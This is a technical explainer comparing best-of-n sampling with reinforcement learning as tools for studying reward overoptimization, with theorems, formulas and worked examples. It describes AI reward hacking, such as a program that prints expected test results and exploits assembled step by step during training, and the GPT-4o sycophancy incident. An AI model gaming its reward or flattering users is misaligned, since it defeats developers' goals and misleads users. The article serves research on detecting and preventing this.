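# What best-of-n experiments can and cannot reveal about overoptimization in reinforcement learning

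## Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and the question of substitution

Developers often improve a language model's answers by scoring them and favouring the ones that score well. The two main methods are best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so optimising it too far with either method can make the answers worse.

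Researchers often study overoptimization with best-of-n, which takes little compute and is easy to analyse, and draw lessons from it about reinforcement learning. Those lessons do not automatically carry over, because the two methods can use the same score in very different ways.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that praised and agreed with nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the primary rewards during training. Offline benchmark results looked good, and testers who compared the old and new versions preferred the new one. Expert testers said it "felt off",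 but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

The ratings were a proxy reward, the imperfect score that training optimizes. A proxy reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic test, such as a set of checks that a program must pass. The gold reward stands for what people really want, and experimenters use it only for measurement. It may come from human judges, an answer key, or a second, larger reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a larger reward model to avoid the expense of human labels.

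In a typical experiment, the proxy and gold rewards both rise at first because they agree about most ordinary answers. Later the gold reward levels off and falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Overoptimization is the stretch in which more optimization of the proxy lowers the gold reward. As Lambert points out, this differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns a higher proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches the goal. Reward hacking is a narrower term for earning a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task, as when a program recognises its test cases and prints the expected results.

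According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), the gold reward falls because a reward model can be accurate on typical answers from the original model but inaccurate on the answers that selection picks. Selection favors high scores, and some scores are high only because the reward model has made a mistake.

The fall is not inevitable, however. For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. This analysis yields four patterns, including steady improvement and reward hacking. If the scores follow bell curves, hacking can set in when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. The highest-scoring answer, which best-of-n selects, may then be incorrect even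 if correct answers score better on average.

### Selecting from a fixed model

Best-of-n begins with a base model, which stays fixed throughout. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Draw n independent answers from the base model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward and discard the others.

Best-of-n does not change the base model's parameters, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new model because it returns high-scoring answers more often. Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. With n = 1 the policy is the base model, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

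### Changing the model

Reinforcement learning starts from the same base model and may use the same proxy reward, but it runs in a loop. The training program samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. It then samples again from the changed model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two standard algorithms of this kind. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes PPO as maximizing the reward through many small updates to the policy. Data sampled from the most recent version of the policy are called "on-policy" (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

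Best-of-n selects from a fixed distribution, while reinforcement learning changes the distribution it samples from. Suppose that a rare kind of answer earns a high score through a flaw in the reward. Best-of-n will return such an answer if one turns up among the n draws, but doing so does not make such answers more likely on the next prompt. A reinforcement learning update can make them more common in the next batch, and the following update then reinforces them further.

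Best-of-n is also limited to what the base model produces within n draws. In practice it stays within the model's effective support, which is the set of answers likely enough to turn up in a realistic number of samples. In principle a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, but an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in 64 samples.

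### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To compare the methods, researchers need a measure of how much optimization each has applied. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

KL(optimized ‖ base) = average of log [ p_optimized(answer) / p_base(answer) ]

The average is over answers from the optimized policy. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, or how many times more likely an answer has become. The KL divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if the two policies are identical.

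OpenAI illustrated the scale of KL divergence in a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its example was a policy that samples from the base model until an answer falls into a chosen subset. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. If the subset makes up 5% of the base model's output, for example, the divergence is about 3 nats.

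For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Each answer has a percentile u between 0 and 1, given by where its proxy reward falls among the base model's answers, so u is uniform under the base model. The highest of n draws lies below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of this probability, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is the ratio of the best-of-n density to the base model's density. The very best answers therefore become n times as likely, and poor answers almost never appear. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers, which equals log n − (n−1)/n. The first term comes from the factor n and the second from uⁿ⁻¹.

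| n | KL divergence in nats | Share of base-model output with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, and showed that it can be far too high. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer. The formula is therefore accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form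 answers but a poor one for yes-or-no questions.

Reinforcement learning has no comparable formula for KL divergence from the base model, so researchers must estimate it from samples during training. Many training set-ups use KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which raises the expected proxy reward while either limiting this divergence or subtracting a penalty for it. The exact optimum of this objective is the tilted policy, which multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the results to sum to one.

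### Why best-of-n became the laboratory stand-in

Much of the appeal of best-of-n is practical. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning on a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a text-based web browser. *WebGPT* notes that best-of-n needs no additional training and avoids the tuning of hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update) that reinforcement learning requires. When a training run disappoints, the cause may be a bad reward or a bad choice of settings, and best-of-n largely rules out the settings. The researcher also knows the KL divergence in advance, at least approximately, from n alone.

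There is a statistical advantage as well. The obvious way to measure best-of-n is to run it many times and average the gold rewards of the winners, but this uses up n answers for every single measurement. Nakano and colleagues derived a much more economical method. Draw one pool of N answers, sort them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and consider every possible subset of size n. The answer at rank i wins in exactly C(i−1, n−1) of these subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of gold reward is therefore:

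Σ gold(i) × C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), for i from n to N

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, and the same pool serves every n up to N. In an invented example, four answers, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward, have gold rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 2. The proxy overrates the last answer. For n = 1, the estimate is the plain average, 2.75. For n = 2, the four answers score highest in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the six possible pairs, which gives 3.17. The estimate drops back to 2.75 for n = 3 and to 2 for n = 4, so four samples are enough to show a rise and fall. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) averages over all subsets of one pool in the same way to measure best-of-n for image generators.

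OpenAI's 2022 post recommended best-of-n for empirical studies of Goodhart's law because it performs reliably and is mathematically simple. Its main limitation, according to the post, is that it can apply only a modest amount of optimization, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. On tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n takes about 60,000 samples per prompt. The post also cautioned that a nat is not equivalent across the two methods, since at small KL divergences best-of-n improves more per nat than reinforcement learning does.

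In the web-browsing experiment, human judges preferred best-of-64 answers to the base model's 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the base model's only 58% of the time. Best-of-64 moves at most 3.17 nats from the base model, whereas Nakano and colleagues stopped the reinforcement learning run for their largest model at about 12. They suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better, including that it uses more computation on each question and can visit many more websites. They also trained the reward model mainly on answers from the base model and from best-of-n, which they suggest may have made it harder to overoptimize with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. If so, a reward model can seem robust in a best-of-n test partly because the test resembles its training data.

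Developers cannot avoid the issue by using best-of-n for everything, because it takes extra compute for every answer. In Bhatnagar's calculation for an image generator, best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating a single image with the model trained with reinforcement learning, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training are recovered after about 134,000 prompts. A service with many users will reach that number quickly.

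Some researchers who use best-of-n as a stand-in for reinforcement learning point out its limits. In one small experiment posted on a forum, a researcher had a weak 1.6-billion-parameter model write solutions to mathematics problems, trained a classifier to recognise solutions that led to correct answers, and kept whichever of n solutions the classifier rated highest. As n grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell, much as in larger studies of overoptimization, but the researcher cautioned that best-of-n does not capture the dynamics of real training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, similarly says that best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged and is better seen as a way to use more computation on each answer, but that comparisons with PPO remain valid "in some contexts".

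### What best-of-n would have to predict

Whether best-of-n can substitute for reinforcement learning depends on what the researcher hopes to learn. Someone deciding when to stop a training run needs to know the shape of the gold-reward curve, including where it peaks and how steeply it falls afterwards. Predicting this from best-of-n requires matching each n to an amount of training, and the web-browsing results suggest that KL divergence alone is not enough to do that.

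Choosing between reward models demands less of best-of-n experiments, because it requires only a ranking. The experiments could misplace the peak in true reward for every reward model and still correctly show which one holds up better under optimization.

A developer worried about reward hacking wants to know which exploits will appear in training, and how soon. The hacking onset is the training step at which reward hacking first reaches a chosen share of sampled answers. Much depends on how rare an exploit is under the base model. If it occurs in one answer in a million, best-of-64 will sample it on roughly one prompt in 16,000, and even best-of-60,000 will miss it on about 94% of prompts. A training run spreads its samples over many prompts and steps, and sampling an exploit once can make it more likely to be sampled again. Training may, however, mostly amplify exploits that a few hundred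 samples from the base model would have revealed.

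## Proofs that best-of-n approaches the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Several theorems come close to showing that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produce the same policy. If the policies were identical, each answer, including any exploit, would have the same probability under both, and an experiment on one method would count as an experiment on the other. However, the theorems compare best-of-n with the tilted policy, the exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, not with a network trained by PPO or GRPO.

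### The tilted policy

KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward under π − (1/α) × KL(π ‖ base)

The number α sets how much the reward counts against the KL divergence. (Many papers write β for 1/α.) To find the best policy, define

tilted(y) = base(y) × exp(α·r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of answer y, and Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(α·r(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

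(1/α) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ tilted)]

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π is the tilted policy. If the developer limits the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, the optimum is again a tilted policy, with α just large enough for the divergence to reach the limit.

Each extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's density ratio by exp(α), which is about 2.7 when α is 1. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative frequencies, and an answer the base model never gives still has probability zero.

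Best-of-n also reweights the base model's answers, but its density ratio, n·uⁿ⁻¹, depends only on an answer's percentile u, not on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose three equally likely answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-2 returns them 11%, 33% and 56% of the time, and the tilted policy with α = 1 returns them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If the top reward rises from 2 to 10, the best-of-2 percentages stay the same, while the tilted policy returns the top answer 99.98% of the time. The two methods therefore cannot agree for every reward, and they are especially unlikely to agree when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Any proof that they agree has to restrict the rewards, the answers or both.

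### Why the two methods agree on long answers

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved such a result for a simplified language model that writes answers of m tokens (words or word fragments). They made two assumptions:

- The model draws every token independently from the same distribution, so it has no memory of what it has already written.
- The reward of an answer is the sum of the rewards of its tokens.

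They also required that every token have a probability above some minimum, and that no two tokens have the same probability or the same reward.

The tilted policy has a KL budget of δ nats per token, or mδ for an answer of m tokens, and best-of-n uses n = exp(mδ) draws. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n = mδ, so both methods stay within the same budget.

They agree because an answer's reward depends only on its composition, the share of each token in it. Most long answers from the base model have a composition close to the base probabilities. By Sanov's theorem, a standard result about rare events, a composition that lies d nats per token away appears with probability roughly exp(−md). Among exp(mδ) draws, compositions with d below δ will appear, but those with d above δ almost never will. Best-of-n returns the highest-reward composition that appears. Reinforcement learning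 with a budget of δ nats per token also looks for the highest reward within that distance.

Yang and colleagues proved that, as m grows, the composition and average reward per token of the best-of-n answer converge to those of the tilted policy. The KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

For this to work, the number of draws has to grow exponentially with the length of the answer. At 0.11 nats per token, the theorem requires 3 draws for 10-token answers, 60,000 for 100-token answers, and about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for 1,000-token answers. Under similar assumptions, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) showed that the n needed to raise the average reward per token by a fixed amount also grows exponentially with length. Real experiments hold n at 64 or 1,000 regardless of answer length, so they do not increase n with length as the theorem's limit requires.

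### A three-symbol example

Yang and colleagues illustrated their result with a model of three symbols, whose base probabilities are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The reward for each symbol is the logarithm of its probability under a second distribution, (2/3, 1/9, 2/9), so the first symbol has the highest reward (−0.41) and the second the lowest (−2.20). The budget is 0.11 nats per symbol and sequences are 10 symbols long, so the total is 1.1 nats and n = exp(1.1), or about 3.

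With these rewards, tilting means multiplying each base probability by the second distribution's probability raised to the power α. An α of about 0.71 uses the whole budget. The products are 0.150, 0.063 and 0.172, and dividing them by their sum gives the optimum.

| Policy | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 | Symbol 3 | Average reward of a 10-symbol answer | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
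| Base model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −14.9 | 0 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 | −13.2 | at most 0.43 |
| Tilted policy | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | −11.9 | 1.10 |

The best-of-3 average is only about halfway from the base model's average to the optimum, though Yang and colleagues call it "remarkably close". The main reason is that best-of-3 uses less than half of its KL budget of log 3, or 1.1 nats. Log n is a loose upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, and the standard formula, log n − (n−1)/n, gives 0.43 nats for n = 3. Reaching 1.1 nats would take n = 7. The difference between log n and the formula is always less than one nat, which hardly matters for an answer of several thousand tokens but is most of the budget for an answer of ten.

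Best-of-n also makes the symbols in an answer depend on one another, while the tilted policy keeps them independent in this model. With the same probabilities and rewards, best-of-2 on two-symbol answers returns the first symbol twice 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for independent draws with the same overall frequencies.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives another three-symbol example, with base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays clearly below the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reaches about 50. The paper proposes a softer rule, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(α·r). For a fixed α, this rule converges to the tilted policy, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's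 bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with about 130 draws when α is 4 and about 55,000 when α is 10. Researchers can therefore use sampling to study the exact optimum, provided the optimization is mild.

### From similar rewards to similar policies

Lemma 2 of Yang and colleagues requires neither of the two assumptions. If any policy stays within the KL budget and its average reward is within ε of the best possible for that budget, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most αε. A policy that nearly matches the optimum's reward at the same KL divergence is therefore close to the optimum itself.

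The lemma follows from an identity that also appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024):

KL(π ‖ tilted) = [KL(π ‖ base) − KL(tilted ‖ base)] + α × [reward of tilted − reward of π]

If a policy stays within the budget, the first bracket is zero or negative, which leaves at most αε. In the three-symbol example, best-of-3 falls about 1.35 short of the optimum's reward, so by the lemma, it is within 0.96 nats of the tilted policy. The full identity also accounts for the unused budget, which tightens the limit to 0.29 nats.

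The guarantee weakens as optimization gets stronger, because α grows with the budget. In the same example, α is 0.71 at 0.11 nats per symbol and about 1.54 at 0.5 nats. It grows without limit as the budget approaches 1.61 nats, the KL divergence of a policy that always writes the first symbol. As α grows, the same shortfall in reward allows a larger difference between the policies. The lemma is therefore least informative under strong optimization, which is when overoptimization occurs.

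The lemma also measures KL divergence in a direction that penalizes missing answers only lightly. Suppose that 5% of the tilted policy's answers exploit a flaw in the reward, and that a second policy never gives those answers but gives the others in the same proportions. The divergence of the second policy from the tilted policy is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. A best-of-n experiment could come this close to the optimum and show no sign of the exploit.

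### Models with memory and the case of exact equality

Real language models choose each token in light of the earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the theorem to Markov models, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A state can include a fixed number of recent tokens. The extension has four conditions:

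- Every state can eventually lead to every other state, and the model does not move through them in a fixed cycle.
- The first state comes from the model's long-run distribution.
- The reward is a sum of terms, each of which depends on two neighbouring states.
- The number of draws is again exp(mδ).

Again, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by length, goes to zero. This improves on the result for independent tokens, but the condition on the reward is still demanding. A reward model that checks whether a proof is valid, or a test that runs a program, scores the answer as a whole, and that score usually cannot be written as a sum over neighbouring states.

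Balasundaram and Rameshwar also asked when the two policies are exactly equal for single-step answers. If no two answers have the same reward, the policies are equal only if there is a highest possible reward and the probability of scoring below a given level falls exponentially as that level moves down from the maximum. This is because the density ratio of best-of-n, n·uⁿ⁻¹, equals n × exp((n−1)·log u), which makes best-of-n exactly the tilted policy for a reward equal to the logarithm of the percentile u.

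This may help to explain a numerical result that Yang and colleagues called striking. They generated random base and reward distributions over more than 1,000 symbols and found that best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 symbols, it stayed within 0.5 nats. If they generated the reward distribution by rescaling uniform random numbers, the rewards would be logarithms of uniform numbers, which have the distribution that makes best-of-n and the optimal policy equal. Scores from a trained reward model may not have this distribution.

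### How much KL divergence best-of-n really uses

All of these comparisons depend on knowing the KL divergence of best-of-n, which the standard formula overstates when the same answer is likely to be drawn more than once. Beirami and colleagues showed that the error can be large when n times the base model's probability of the returned answer is well above one.

In one of their examples, there are five possible answers. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 64, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best answer, and the policy's true KL divergence is about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The true value then barely changes until n approaches 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear. An experimenter who plotted results against the formula would see a steady increase in optimization even where the policy was hardly changing.

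The problem also arises with real models. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", to which it gives very few different answers. The formula already gave too high a value at n = 20. Their proposed estimate, which uses the base probability of the returned answer, stayed close to the true value in their tests.

The formula can overstate the KL divergence but never understate it, so published curves that rely on it may make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. Correcting any overstatement would widen the gap that experimenters have found between best-of-n and PPO, which needs far more KL divergence for a similar gain.

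### Near-optimal win rates

Best-of-n does very well if the goal is to beat the base model as often as possible. The win rate is the probability that an answer from the policy scores higher than a fresh answer from the base model. Best-of-n loses only if the fresh answer is the best of all n + 1, which happens with probability 1/(n+1), so its win rate is n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues proved that this too is an upper bound, because ties reduce the win rate. When the base model has two equally likely answers, the win rate never exceeds 75%.

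Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. They assumed continuous rewards, which rule out ties. The best policy is a tilted policy that uses an answer's percentile in place of its raw reward. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, this policy wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At the KL divergence of best-of-64, both win 98.46% of the time.

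Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning on a reward transformed by a suitable increasing function. The transformation matters because training on raw scores favors an answer with an exceptionally high score much more strongly than training on percentiles does, as the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 10 showed.

Policies with nearly equal win rates can also differ in how often they return a particular answer. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three answers that have base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-2 returns the top answer 19% of the time and has a win rate of 62.6%. The policy with the highest win rate at the same KL divergence returns the top answer 24% of the time and has a win rate of 63.2%. If the top answer were an exploit, the two policies would differ by about 5 percentage points in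 how often they hacked the reward, but by only about 0.6 points in win rate.

The win rates in these calculations are also computed with the same reward that selects the answers. When that reward is a proxy, a high win rate shows only that the new answers usually score higher on the proxy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that, under mild conditions on the base model and the reward model, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate but still open to reward hacking. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that how well best-of-n works depends critically on the quality of the proxy reward.

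### Unusual answers

The theorem from Yang and colleagues describes typical answers. They also conjectured that unusually low or high rewards become rarer at the same exponential rate under best-of-n as under the tilted policy, but later work contradicts this.

Best-of-n returns a poor answer only if all n draws are poor. As a step in their proof, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the probability of this is doubly exponentially small, meaning it is at most e^(−x), where x grows exponentially with length. Yang and colleagues proved that under the tilted policy, the probability of a poor answer shrinks only exponentially with length.

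The conjecture also fails at high rewards. The density ratio of best-of-n cannot exceed n, while the tilted policy's is already about n for a typical answer and keeps growing with the reward. Answers with unusually high rewards are therefore exponentially more common under the tilted policy than under best-of-n.

A bell curve shows how large the difference can be. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a formula, which holds under strong assumptions, for the tilted policy that best resembles best-of-n:

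α ≈ [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))] / σ

Here σ is the spread of the base model's rewards. For n = 64 and σ = 1, the formula gives an α of about 2.2. If the rewards follow a bell curve, tilting by this amount moves the curve up by 2.2 standard deviations and leaves its width unchanged. About 1.4% of the tilted policy's answers then score below the base model's average, while best-of-64 returns such an answer once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. The tilted policy also scores more than four standard deviations above the base average on 3.6% of its answers, compared with 0.2% for best-of-64.

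The upper end matters more for overoptimization, because extreme scores are often the reward model's mistakes. Even if training reached the exact optimum and n and α were matched as closely as possible, best-of-64 would produce answers at this end 18 times less often than the trained policy in this example.

### Divergence per token and in total

Yang and colleagues' theorem is about the KL divergence between the two policies divided by the length of the answer, though they describe the divergence itself as vanishingly small. A divergence of 100 nats over 10,000 tokens is only 0.01 nats per token, but policies with a total divergence of 100 nats can behave very differently.

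In their model with independent tokens, the total divergence grows with the answer length m, roughly as half the logarithm of m. The total reward of the tilted policy's answers varies by an amount proportional to √m, whereas the reward of the best-of-n winner stays within a band of roughly constant width. As m grows, the tilted policy therefore puts less and less of its probability inside that band. The divergence grows slowly, but its growth means that long answers do not make the two policies interchangeable.

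The distinction determines what the theorem implies about gold reward, which the theorem doesn't mention. For any gold reward, Pinsker's inequality says that two policies' averages differ by at most √(KL/2) times the reward's range. A total divergence of 0.01 nats limits the difference to 7% of the range. The 0.29 nats in the three-symbol example limits it to 38%, and beyond 2 nats the bound rules out nothing.

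A small divergence per token is still enough for best-of-n to predict the gold reward if that reward is an average over tokens, such as the share of polite words in an answer. The compositions of the answers converge, so the gold reward per token must converge too. Under these assumptions, best-of-n would correctly predict the whole rise and fall of the gold reward. But many failures that worry developers are not such averages. For example, one line that prints the expected test results can make a long program worthless while hardly changing its composition.

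### From the optimum to a training run

The theorems do not cover gradient updates. PPO and GRPO may stop well before the tilted policy or end at a different policy. Lemma 2 would apply to the trained network if someone could measure how far its reward falls short of the highest reward achievable at its KL divergence, but nobody knows that maximum exactly for a real language model.

Training also distributes KL divergence across prompts differently from best-of-n. Yang and colleagues give every prompt the same KL budget, and best-of-n does much the same, since the standard formula for its KL divergence depends only on n. A training run normally applies one penalty to all prompts, which fixes α but lets the KL divergence vary by prompt. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy's KL divergence on that prompt is α²σ²/2. With α = 1,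 that is 0.5 nats for a prompt where σ is 1 and 4.5 nats for one where σ is 3. A best-of-n experiment that matches the average of 2.5 nats would optimize harder than training does on the first prompt and less hard on the second, where the proxy reward's errors can be larger.

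## Arguments and theorems that separate selection from training

The theorems that link best-of-n to reinforcement learning are about typical answers, while the arguments for treating the two methods differently are mostly about rare ones. Best-of-n can make a rare answer more common only up to a fixed limit, and that limit does not apply to training.

### How far best-of-n can raise an answer's probability

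Best-of-n can only return an answer that it has drawn. If an answer has probability p under the base model, the chance of drawing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most np. Best-of-n therefore cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. The same limit applies to any group of answers, such as all those that exploit a particular flaw in the reward.

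Beirami and colleagues worked out the exact probability of each answer under best-of-n when no two answers have the same reward. It is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a base-model answer scores no higher than this one and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For an exploit that outscores everything else, F is 1 and G is 1 − p, so best-of-n returns the exploit with probability exactly 1 − (1−p)ⁿ:

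| Exploit's probability under the base model | Best-of-64 | Best-of-1,000 | Best-of-60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000064% | 0.0001% | 0.006% |

These are the highest possible values. If other answers sometimes outscore the exploit, best-of-n returns it less often.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. Within the 3.17 nats that best-of-64 uses, another policy could return the one-in-a-million exploit 27% of the time, by making the exploit about 270,000 times as likely and scaling down the probabilities of all other answers in proportion. This is possible because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, which is modest even when the ratio is enormous.

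The bounds on Rényi divergences in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* show the same contrast. This family includes KL divergence, and its higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. For best-of-64, the bound is 3.17 nats for KL divergence and 3.47 nats at order 2, and it approaches log 64, or 4.16 nats, as the order increases. This limit is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For the policy that returns the exploit 27% of the time, that logarithm is about 12.5 nats.

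### Formal and effective support

An ordinary base language model has some chance of producing any answer that training can find, unless rounding errors or a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens reduces that chance to zero. LawrenceC made this point in an AI Alignment Forum comment on Buck's (2022) post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

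The base model gives a nonzero probability to nearly every answer that training could produce, so nearly all of them are in its formal support. Its effective support, the set of answers likely enough to appear in a practical number of samples, is far smaller. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences 30 or more nats away from the base model, and that matching this by selection would take about exp(30), or 10 trillion, samples per prompt.

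The number of samples alone does not explain the difference. A training run that draws 512 answers at each of 1,000 steps and a best-of-1,000 experiment on 512 prompts both draw 512,000 answers. If the policy did not change, each would have a 40% chance of drawing a one-in-a-million exploit at least once. However, drawing the exploit can make later draws of it more likely only in training.

### Building an exploit from partial successes

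Training can also reach an exploit that no early sample contains. Suppose an exploit requires ten independent choices, the base model makes each one with probability 0.1, and the proxy reward gives one point for each. The base model then makes all ten choices in one answer in ten billion.

The best of 60,000 answers has six of the choices 58% of the time, seven 40% of the time, and eight or more about 2% of the time. The chance that any of the 60,000 has all ten is about six in a million. It would take about 7 billion draws to have an even chance of seeing the complete exploit.

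Training can get there with far fewer samples:

1. Answers in the first batch have one of the ten choices on average, but a few have three or four.
2. The update makes the choices in those higher-scoring answers more likely. Different answers contribute different choices, so no single answer needs to have them all.
3. Once each choice has a probability of 0.5, about one answer in 1,000 is the complete exploit, and a large batch will probably contain it.
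4. When each choice reaches 0.9, 35% of answers have all ten. At 0.99, 90% do.

The complete exploit is much more common under the tilted policy than under best-of-n at the same KL divergence. In this example, best-of-60,000 is 9.4 nats from the base model, and its answers average 6.4 of the ten choices. A tilted policy at the same distance makes each choice two-thirds of the time, for an average of 6.7. But it produces the complete exploit in 1.7% of answers, nearly 3,000 times as often as best-of-60,000. The two methods would look almost the same on a plot of average proxy reward against KL divergence.

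The argument depends on partial credit. If the reward is one point for all ten choices and nothing otherwise, the initial gradient for each choice is a billion times smaller than with partial credit. In practice, training would get no signal, because a run that drew a million answers from the base model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a success, and until it did, every answer would earn the same reward. Best-of-n would be choosing at random among answers with equal scores. Adaptive search therefore gives training an advantage only when the intermediate steps toward an exploit also raise the reward.

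With partial credit, samples from the base model contain some warning. The 60,000 answers would show the reward rising steadily as the number of choices goes from zero to seven, and a researcher could guess that the trend continues. Best-of-n would miss the gold reward of an answer with all ten choices, which could be much lower if the harm appears only when the exploit is complete.

The limit comes from selecting whole answers at once, and blockwise best-of-n can avoid it without changing the model's parameters. It writes an answer in blocks and keeps the best of several candidates for each block, so it needs a reward that can score unfinished answers. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. If each of the ten choices falls in its own block and the method samples 64 candidates per block, it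 completes the exploit 99% of the time with only 640 candidate blocks. Blockwise selection may therefore be a better stand-in for training than ordinary best-of-n for exploits that develop step by step.

### Whether training breaks correlations that selection preserves

Training might also differ from selection on ordinary answers, if it raises the proxy reward in a way that leaves the gold reward behind. In the discussion under Buck's post, a commenter called davidad argued for this in four steps:

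1. Human raters make systematic mistakes. They approve of impressive-looking fabrications, for example, much more than of "I don't know".
2. A model trained to predict text preserves some of the correlations in human writing, such as the one between looking well reasoned and being consistent.
3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break these correlations in favor of whatever raters reward.
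4. Filtering finished answers preserves the correlations, so the answers that pass are more likely to have the quality the raters wanted.

Buck agreed with the first two steps but was unsure about the others. The tilted policy only reweights the base model's answers, so Buck saw no reason why training with a KL penalty should generally do more damage than best-of-n. Buck added that the comparison depends on how the overseer's score and an answer's true value vary together.

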